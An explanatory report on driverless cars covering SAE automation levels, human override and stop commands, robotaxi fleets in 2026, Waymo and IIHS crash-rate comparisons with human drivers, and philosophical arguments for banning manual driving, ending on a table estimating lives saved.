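# Would self-driving cars end manual driving and sports cars, and should people keep the power to override them?

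## What do "fully self-driving", "obsolete" and "human override" mean?

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system, or ADS. Such cars now carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities with nobody in the driver's seat, which has made two old questions practical. The first is whether people will go on driving themselves, and what will happen to the cars they buy mainly for the pleasure of driving. The second is whether someone riding in a self-driving car should be able to override it when something odd happens. A person can answer the two differently, for example by opposing any ban on human driving but seeing no use for a steering wheel in a self-driving taxi.

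Much of the disagreement comes from loosely used terms. "Fully self-driving" can mean a taxi with no one in the driver's seat, or Tesla's Full Self-Driving, an option that requires the driver to watch the road for the whole trip.

### Who watches the road, and who steps in

The standard terms come from SAE International, an engineering body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). For people in the car, the levels differ mainly in who has to watch the road while the system is on and who has to act when it fails or meets conditions it cannot handle.

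| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails or reaches its limits | If the occupant falls asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The human driver | The human driver | Nobody is watching the road |
| 3 | The ADS, in certain conditions | The human, on request | The request may go unanswered |
| 4 | The ADS, in certain conditions | The ADS, by stopping safely | The car may stop short of the destination |
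| 5 | The ADS, wherever a person could drive | The ADS, by stopping safely | The trip normally continues |

At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, says that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but in ordinary speech it covers everything up to Level 2, which is the more useful sense. General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are all Level 2, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted. If the driver nods off while using one of these systems, no one is driving the car. Some makers add a camera to catch this. BMWBLOG described a Level 2 BMW that will not pull away from a green light if the camera finds the driver inattentive, but the driver is still responsible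 for watching the road.

Level 3 is the lowest level at which the ADS drives. The person may look away, and Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts* describes them as serving "as a backstop rather than as a monitor". SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user. According to the SAE role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, they must be receptive to requests to intervene and to vehicle failures that affect the driving, and must respond in good time. Someone reading email can do that, but someone asleep may not. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reported that the 2021 revision acknowledged "the possibility of some automated fallback" at Level 3, so a Level 3 car may be able to stop itself when nobody responds, but the level alone doesn't guarantee this.

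At Level 4, that guarantee is part of the definition. *Driving Automation Definitions* says that a Level 3 user may have to drive to keep the trip safe, while a Level 4 user may have to drive only to reach the destination. In *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the carmakers' trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a Level 3 system that meets a snowstorm may alert the driver to resume driving, whereas a Level 4 system brings the car to safety by itself when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle. If the system works as designed, a sleeping passenger would be safe but might not reach the destination.

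S&P Global (2026) places liability with the driver at Level 2 and with the manufacturer from Level 3 upward, though the details of national laws differ.

The levels describe how much a system relies on its user, not how skilled it is. A Level 2 system may handle junctions, traffic lights and dense city streets, but its user must keep watching the road. A Level 3 system may work only in a motorway traffic jam, but its user can stop watching while it drives. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can offer Level 3 on the motorway and Level 2 in town.

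### The conditions a system can handle

Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 option for the 7 Series, had a very narrow domain. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and BMWBLOG listed roadworks, toll plazas, rain and temperatures below 3°C among the conditions in which it couldn't be used.

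When a car leaves its domain or something breaks, a person or the system has to respond. SAE International calls this response the fallback. *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of its standard, defines fallback as either continuing to drive or achieving a minimal risk condition, which is the safe stopped state a car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. "Minimal" is relative, because stopping on a motorway shoulder is riskier than stopping in an empty side street.

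An edge case is a rare road situation that an ADS may not have been designed or trained to handle, such as a stop sign lying flat on the verge. Edge cases can occur inside the system's domain, even on a clear day on a familiar street.

"Fully self-driving" can reasonably be taken to mean driverless. A driverless car is a Level 4 or 5 car operating with no human driver, whether or not it has a steering wheel. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Today's robotaxis are Level 4 because they operate only in limited service areas. No car has reached Level 5 yet.

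### Cars with and without controls

A manual-only car has no automated driving system (ADS), so a person must drive it. "Manual" doesn't refer to the gearbox, so the term includes automatic sports cars. It also includes a Tesla whose only automation is Level 2, no matter how much of the steering the software does.

A dual-mode car can drive itself and can also be driven by a person. The BMW with Personal Pilot was one, though it could drive itself only in a narrow range of conditions. Tensor's personal Level 4 car, which the owner can drive or summon, is a more ambitious example. *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, says the company promised deliveries in 2026, but this still needs confirming.

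Some cars are built without manual controls. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and neither does the robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, has mostly adapted conventional vehicles and kept the wheel and pedals, as The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* explained. A Waymo car's hardware is therefore dual-mode, though its passengers don't drive it.

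The Alliance's guide describes the driver at Level 4 as "not allowed to intervene". That fits a car without controls but not Level 4 in general, because *Driving Automation Definitions* allows for trips on which a person never needs to drive but may choose to.

### How manual driving could become obsolete

Manual driving could end by law. The most sweeping option is an automated-driving mandate, which would require cars to be driven by an automated driving system (ADS). Many existing laws only permit automated driving. A legislature could also choose a middle course and close certain roads or lanes to human drivers.

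Manual driving could also end because of cost, without a ban. Insurance for human drivers might become more expensive, or driverless taxis and buses might become so cheap that owning a car seems extravagant. O'Malley (2026) argues in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* that the driver is the most expensive part of running a taxi or a bus, so removing the driver should allow cheaper and more frequent services. He adds that people keep a car partly for the rare trip at four in the morning, and will give it up only once they trust that a ride will come.

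Manual driving could also become obsolete because people lose interest in it. It would stay legal and affordable, but fewer teenagers would learn to drive, and fewer buyers would pay extra for a car that is fun to steer.

Each of these would affect a sports car owner differently. A ban could restrict the car to race tracks. High costs would make driving it a hobby for the rich. If people lost interest in driving, the owner could still drive anywhere, but manufacturers would have less and less reason to build a replacement. The causes may also reinforce one another, because a country with few drivers has few voters who would object to a ban.

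### What counts as an override

An override is any power a person has to change what an ADS is doing. Choosing where to go doesn't count, because SAE treats decisions about whether, when and where to travel as separate from the driving task. The term also doesn't cover Level 2 systems, because the human is already driving and the assistance disengages as soon as the driver asks.

Most people picture human override as a takeover, in which an occupant begins to steer or brake. This requires controls in the car and an occupant who is awake, able to drive and aware of what is happening on the road.

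A stop command is much less demanding than a takeover, because the occupant only orders the car to stop and the ADS decides how and where to do it safely. A child or a blind passenger who could not take over the driving could still use one. The draft SELF DRIVE Act, which two members of the US Congress released in January 2026, would have required passenger-carrying Level 4 and 5 cars to offer a stop command. According to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, occupants would need a way to order the car into a minimal risk condition and then get out safely.

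In remote assistance, a worker in an operations centre advises the car or gives it permission, for instance to pass a lorry blocking the lane, while the ADS still does the steering. In remote driving, the worker controls the car directly. Tesla has told the US road safety regulator that its teleoperators sometimes move cars themselves, and The Next Web reported that two Tesla robotaxis crashed at low speed while teleoperators were controlling them.

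These powers belong to different people. A robotaxi company can keep plenty of human override by having staff watch over every car, while the passenger has no control.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures, but *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the total at about 4,000 cars in October, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) added a reported interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The service covered 15 American metropolitan areas, according to an enthusiast's count in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026).

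Ridership is easier to measure, at least in California, where the state regulator collects the numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. The last national figure, from June, was more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities, and Waymo has opened in several more since. Waymo is a real transport service, but its fleet still makes up fewer than two in every 100,000 of the well over 250 million vehicles registered in the United States.

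Tesla's Robotaxi service is smaller. In October it covered six metropolitan areas, most with small service zones, and every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The Cybercab joined the fleet in September (Walford, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab Debut*). By December, a new driverless service had opened on the Las Vegas Strip (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*), and Waymo, the British firm Wayve and China's Baidu were all testing in London.

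Privately owned cars have moved in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Heise's *Autonomous Driving* listed only three models in Germany with a Level 3 option: the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS. Both makers have since retreated from Level 3. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributed this to high cost and few chances to use the feature. BMW had charged €6,000 for it, compared with €1,450 for the Level 2 package in its new iX3. BMW had not changed its position by late November, when Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) again reported weak demand. That same month, Mercedes won German approval for a system that covers the whole route, including city traffic. Ashby's *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (2026) states that the system is Level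 2 and the driver remains responsible.

So most of the private cars whose owners may look away from the road are BMWs and Mercedes sold before the retreat, and their owners may do so only on the motorways and in the conditions in which their systems can operate. General Motors plans to introduce such cars, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. In China, where 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 assistance by July, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) described Level 3 cars as a pilot fleet on designated routes. The carmaker Changan expects mass production only in 2027, as Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026) reported.

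The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that owners can use is still Level 2. The company dropped the name in Europe in October after German objections that it was misleading, and now sells the system there as Tesla Assisted Driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, noted that American buyers still see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only to owners who add their car to the Robotaxi fleet, and only in the zones where that fleet already runs. The company has also talked of delivering Cybercabs to private buyers before the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, pointed out that buyers would have no way to drive the car themselves, and that it could not yet drive itself.

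## How much safer are driverless cars than human drivers?

Most of what researchers know about the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo, the only operator that has published enough mileage to calculate a reliable crash rate. On city streets, its cars have had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. It is too early to say whether they also have fewer fatal crashes. The injury-crash result may not hold for other companies' cars or on snowy country roads.

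### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault, so if another driver rear-ends a Waymo at a red light, that crash is included in Waymo's total.

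| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |

The confidence intervals here were calculated from Waymo's crash counts using the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events. They account for chance variation in those counts, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

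At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 58 crashes in which someone died or suffered a serious injury. Waymo's cars had 3, or about 95 percent fewer. The exact reduction is uncertain because 3 is such a small number. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over that distance could plausibly have had 3, which puts the reduction between 85 and 99 percent. Even so, luck can't account for the gap. The gap has also been stable. Quartz (2026) reported 94 percent fewer serious crashes on the data through March, when the total was about 220 million miles.

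In September, Waymo (2026) estimated that it had prevented 841 injury crashes. The accuracy of that figure depends on the estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

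Researchers who compare Waymo's cars with human drivers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the total miles driven include both cars' miles. Nationally, the police record about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Differences in reporting are harder to deal with. Until June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required companies that run driverless cars to report even very minor bumps. It then brought the threshold closer to the one for human drivers. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often report nothing, and NHTSA estimates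 that the police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the recorded human injury crash rate by 0.68, the estimated share of these crashes that police record. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, so those two comparisons may slightly understate its lead.

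Waymo also weights the benchmark by area, because its cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, reports that the human crash rate in the parts of San Francisco that the commercial service covered most was over 30 percent above the county average. The adjustment is reasonable, and Waymo publishes the data outsiders need to repeat it, but it makes the overall result depend heavily on San Francisco, which supplies more than half of the injury crashes in the benchmark. Without San Francisco, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes drops from 82 to 73 percent.

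The figures on Waymo's page don't adjust for time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for it in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using hourly traffic data and 127 million Waymo miles through September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m., people crashed at two to six times their average rate. Compared with human drivers in the same places at the same hours, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 77 to 88 percent) and 90 percent fewer serious crashes (78 to 100 percent). According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), 53 percent of the injury crashes avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Much of the benefit therefore comes from replacing people at the hours when they drive worst.

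Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that the fatal crash rate in the 50 largest American urban areas is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. Human drivers are therefore harder to beat on freeways, and Waymo's advantage there could be smaller. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides freeway benchmarks to use once Waymo's cars have driven enough miles there.

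### What the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. To address the reporting problem, the researchers removed the driverless cars' trivial crashes rather than adjusting the human figures.

The researchers began with the reports companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records described 977 incidents, because companies often file several reports on one crash. The researchers dropped incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name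 on its side. The answer was yes for only 22 percent, even counting the doubtful cases.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in almost 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles over 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
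|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure, which is 4 percent in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and 3 percent in the paper, is based on two crashes. With one fewer crash, it would have been a reduction of almost half instead. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own comparison now shows 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

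The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes. Geography partly explains it, since Waymo drove mainly within the city, while the human figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. The police data also seem to miss many minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. In the San Francisco records, 53 percent of human drivers' crashes involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, although San Francisco's crashes may instead be unusually severe. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate, but that figure is based on only five crashes.

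Most of the gap between IIHS's 68 percent and Waymo's 82 percent exists because the IIHS figure covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, while Waymo's covers crashes with injuries. When Teoh and colleagues looked only at crashes with injuries, they found 81 percent fewer.

The two methods agree despite using very different inputs. Waymo puts its injury rate at 0.67 per million miles and the human rate at 3.77, while IIHS puts them at 0.28 and 1.49. IIHS excluded minor complaints of pain from Waymo's count, and it did not adjust the human rate for unreported crashes or dense districts. These choices lower both rates by a similar factor, so the ratio hardly changes. The agreement is reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses.

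IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such descriptions. Jang had a language model read all operators' crash reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model reached that conclusion from the written account in only 7 of them.

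Insurance claims are a check that relies less on the company's account, because the people who suffered the damage file them. A 2024 study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo researchers among its authors, covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars drew nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). These were 88 and 92 percent fewer, respectively, than for human drivers. Two injury claims are a small sample, but the result fits the crash data.

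### Which crashes disappear and which remain

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of the expected 93, and 2 single-vehicle crashes instead of 72. They had 88 front-to-rear collisions, only 48 percent fewer than the expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

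In most of those, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another car twice. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit from behind at a rate 40 percent lower than human drivers were, with a confidence interval running from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. This is some evidence against the idea that the cars brake in ways that surprise people, since such braking should cause them to be hit more often.

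Jang found a similar pattern across all operators by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. The mix doesn't show how often any company's cars crash, so a company with a favourable mix could still have a high crash rate.

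Driverless cars also have an advantage unrelated to driving skill, which is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymos in IIHS's sample of crashes were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often automated and human crashes cause injuries. But they can't explain the whole safety result, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments are down 82 percent, the same as injury crashes.

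Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, its injury crashes would double to about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, still 64 percent below the human benchmark.

### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

In 2024, 1.20 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about 3.3 deaths. The national figure includes freeways and rural highways, where Waymo has done little or no driving, so the IIHS data are a closer match. In the four urban areas, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which works out at about 6 over Waymo's distance. (This counts vehicles in fatal crashes, whoever caused them, while the national figure counts people killed.)

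Waymo doesn't publish its fatal crashes as a separate category. They are included in its three serious crashes, so its comparison contains at most three fatal ones. Three fatal crashes when six were expected could easily be chance. Even zero would not be quite conclusive when measured against the national rate, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 4 percent chance of covering this distance without a death. Zero when six were expected would be much more convincing, because the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 400.

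The answer would depend on which human crash rate is used as the benchmark, because fatal crash rates vary enormously by place and time. Scanlon and colleagues found a rate 7.5 times higher in Memphis than in Boston, and 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than during the day on weekdays. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths. But its fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week by June and is growing, so a proper test may be possible within a year or two.

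For now, the evidence on deaths is indirect. A fleet with 95 percent fewer serious crashes is likely to have fewer fatal ones too. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if their software had replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo was testing its own software, and because the test used only crashes that humans had caused, it couldn't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

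### Do the results carry over to other cars and roads?

The history of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, is a good reason not to assume that other makers' driverless cars are as safe as Waymo's. Both companies ran driverless cars in San Francisco in the same period. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared them there, and Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operations that month.

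Driving software can also crash far more often than people do. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. The software crashed about 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every other road user. Autoware's planner isn't a commercial robotaxi, and simulated crashes aren't real ones, but the result shows that a system described as "self-driving" isn't necessarily safe. Zoox, Tesla and the other companies don't publish the mileage outsiders would need to calculate comparable rates for their driverless cars.

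Waymo's results have carried over fairly well to new cities. In Atlanta, where it has driven under 9 million miles, its injury crash rate is 87 percent below the benchmark. It has had no serious crashes there, but only about two would be expected at the benchmark rate. The uncertainty is much larger for a city where Waymo has no record. Jang's insurance model, trained on four cities, produced ranges that an insurer could hardly use to set a price: 0.05 to 11.3 reportable crashes per million miles for Miami and 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston.

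The evidence doesn't cover driving in snow, because none of the five areas gets much of it. It also doesn't cover rural roads, where more people die per mile driven. A system that worked on those roads could save many lives, but its performance on mapped city streets doesn't show that it would work there.

Software updates also complicate the comparison, because one update can change every car in a fleet within days, while human drivers as a group change slowly. The 271.3 million miles cover several generations of Waymo's software, and a serious flaw in the next version could affect thousands of cars at once.

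Privately owned driverless cars would also differ from robotaxis. A robotaxi company can inspect its sensors daily, choose its streets and call the cars in before a storm, while an owner might put off a repair or set out in the storm anyway. Waymo's figures don't apply to Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) either, because the crash record of those cars reflects both the software and the human supervising it.

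### How would a sober, attentive driver compare?

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Someone who never drives that way can fairly object that the average doesn't describe them. Teoh and colleagues likewise note that the comparison reflects how people actually drive, not how well a person could.

The better standard is a driver who is, in Waymo's words, "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo uses a model of such a driver when testing how its software avoids collisions. But it can't calculate a real-world crash rate for these drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

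Some existing data come closer to comparing driverless cars with careful drivers. Swiss Re's researchers also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment and had fewer claims than older cars. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes in every period they examined, including weekday daytime, when fewer drivers are drunk. Neither comparison isolates attentive drivers, but both exclude some of the worst human driving.

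To match Waymo's injury record, a careful driver would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver, including crashes that were someone else's fault. Being sober only partly protects against those. Every two-vehicle rear-end collision has one driver who hits and one who gets hit, so a person who never ran into anyone would still be in about half the average number of these collisions, unless they were also better at avoiding the cars behind them. Waymo's cars therefore seem likely to be safer on city streets than most careful drivers, but by less than 82 percent. Nobody has measured the actual margin, though it matters for any argument that careful people should have to stop driving.

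## Should human driving be banned once machines drive more safely?

Several philosophers and legal scholars think that people should one day lose the freedom to drive on public roads. Most of them accept that ordinary driving is permissible now, but think it will become wrong once a driverless car can make the same trip with less danger to others, because human drivers will then be creating a danger they could easily avoid.

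### The argument for a ban

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, gave the argument its best-known form. Dorf (2016), in *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, and Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, later defended it too. Their reasons differ, but together they support an argument like this:

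1. Everyone who drives on a public road puts other people at risk without their consent.
2. It is wrong to put others at significantly greater risk of death or injury if a safer option would serve the same purpose about as well, at little extra cost.
3. Driverless cars will become significantly less dangerous to other people than human drivers are.
4. They will also serve people's purposes about as well as driving does, at little extra cost.
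5. When that happens, driving yourself on public roads will be wrong.
6. The state may forbid conduct that wrongly endangers other people.
7. The state may therefore ban manual driving on public roads.

Sparrow and Howard argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't consented. They admit that the law has never applied this principle strictly to cars, since governments could save lives by lowering speed limits and choose not to. But they think the public resents risks that travel doesn't require, and cite the popularity of drink-driving laws as evidence.

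Dorf, an American law professor, argues that if driverless cars were ten or a hundred times safer, the deaths and injuries avoided would outweigh the fun some people get from driving, and even the distress of people frightened of being driven by a computer.

Müller and Gogoll use a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan, to argue that the risk of traffic is large enough to matter and that people accept it only if they get something in return. The obvious return is that everyone gets to travel. If driverless cars provided the same travel with less risk, people would get nothing in return for the extra risk from human drivers. Müller and Gogoll would therefore remove manual cars from regular traffic, though they also propose a way to accommodate people who love driving.

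The philosopher Jonathan Webber, writing in The Conversation, compared driving with smoking. Many people enjoy smoking, but governments ban it in public places to protect everyone else. He suggests that drivers could likewise have designated places for their hobby. Webber also wants to use the land that parked cars occupy for homes and wider pavements. That is a reason to have fewer private cars, but it has little to do with who drives them, because private driverless cars need parking space too.

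### Why "drunk robots"?

Sparrow and Howard argue that it would be unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers. Few people would defend a company that released a robot driver with slow reactions and frequent lapses of attention when it could have released a better one. Once better robot drivers exist, a human driver has the same faults by comparison and becomes what Sparrow and Howard call "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". The comparison is about performance, so it applies even to a sober person who is trying hard.

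Sparrow and Howard also consider how safe the machines must be. Young and reckless drivers cause a large share of fatal crashes, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Someone who cares only about total deaths would welcome that car, but someone who objects to endangering one person for the benefit of others might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even the best. The two philosophers expect engineers to close this gap quickly. If that doesn't happen, they favor reducing total deaths, because people would also die during the wait.

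Sparrow and Howard expect the courts to help bring about a ban. A person injured by a human driver might sue, arguing that the driver was negligent to switch off a safer automated driving system. Another might sue the manufacturer for offering manual control at all. But they don't expect a sudden ban on all manual driving, since people keep their cars for years and some are attached to them. They think legislatures are more likely to ban the manual option in new cars, or to make it illegal to drive a car manually on a public road if it can drive itself.

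### The comparison with drunk driving

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, say that Sparrow and Howard don't argue for the comparison with drunkenness, and they try to supply the argument. Their argument applies only if driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, are as useful and reliable, and put other people at less risk. It concerns Level 5 cars, which don't exist yet. Waymo's record goes a long way towards meeting the safety condition on city streets, but most people still can't buy a driverless car or use one for all their trips.

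Bhargava and Berkey argue that drunk driving is wrong because it puts other people in extra danger to save the driver some inconvenience. We expect people who have been drinking not to drive, even if they have to wait for hours or pay for a taxi. A sober person who could take a driverless car at the same price would give up even less. So once the four conditions hold, anyone who condemns drunk drivers should also condemn sober people who drive themselves. Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10 percent greater risk as significant if it fell on a large population, so their argument doesn't require driverless cars to be spectacularly safe.

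The principle requires people to choose the safer way of doing what they want to do only when it is at most modestly more burdensome. It doesn't require anyone to stay at home or take a slow, crowded bus. What it requires can therefore vary from person to person. Someone who already owns an old car may do nothing wrong by continuing to drive it if switching would be expensive.

Bhargava and Berkey compare driverless cars with vaccines to argue that a moral duty can justify a law. Vaccination also protects other people, and that protection grows as more people get vaccinated. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of cars, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. On those figures, each percentage point saves about 110 lives a year up to 10 percent and about 300 between 50 and 90 percent. A driverless-car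 mandate would also avoid two common objections to compulsory vaccination, since it wouldn't put anything into anyone's body or expose people to a new kind of risk. Bhargava and Berkey conclude that the state could ban the production and sale of new manual cars for public roads.

The comparison with vaccines looks weaker now that driverless cars have a safety record. Waymo's cars achieved their low injury rate while sharing the road almost entirely with human drivers. Cars that communicate with one another may be even safer, but most of the benefit on city streets evidently doesn't depend on everyone else switching to driverless cars.

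### How many lives would a ban save?

A simplified example shows how much a ban might add. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the official count of deaths on American roads in 2024 as 39,254. That is about 12 deaths per billion miles. Suppose half of the dead are third parties, meaning people outside the car that caused the crash. Manual cars would then kill 6 third parties per billion miles. Suppose also that driverless cars kill a fifth as many, or 1.2. That reduction is close to Waymo's for injury crashes, though nobody yet knows its advantage on deaths.

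Now imagine a region of about a million people whose cars travel 10 billion miles a year.

| | All cars manual | 90% of miles driverless | Manual driving banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties killed by manual cars | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Third parties killed by driverless cars | 0 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Total per year | 60 | 16.8 | 12 |

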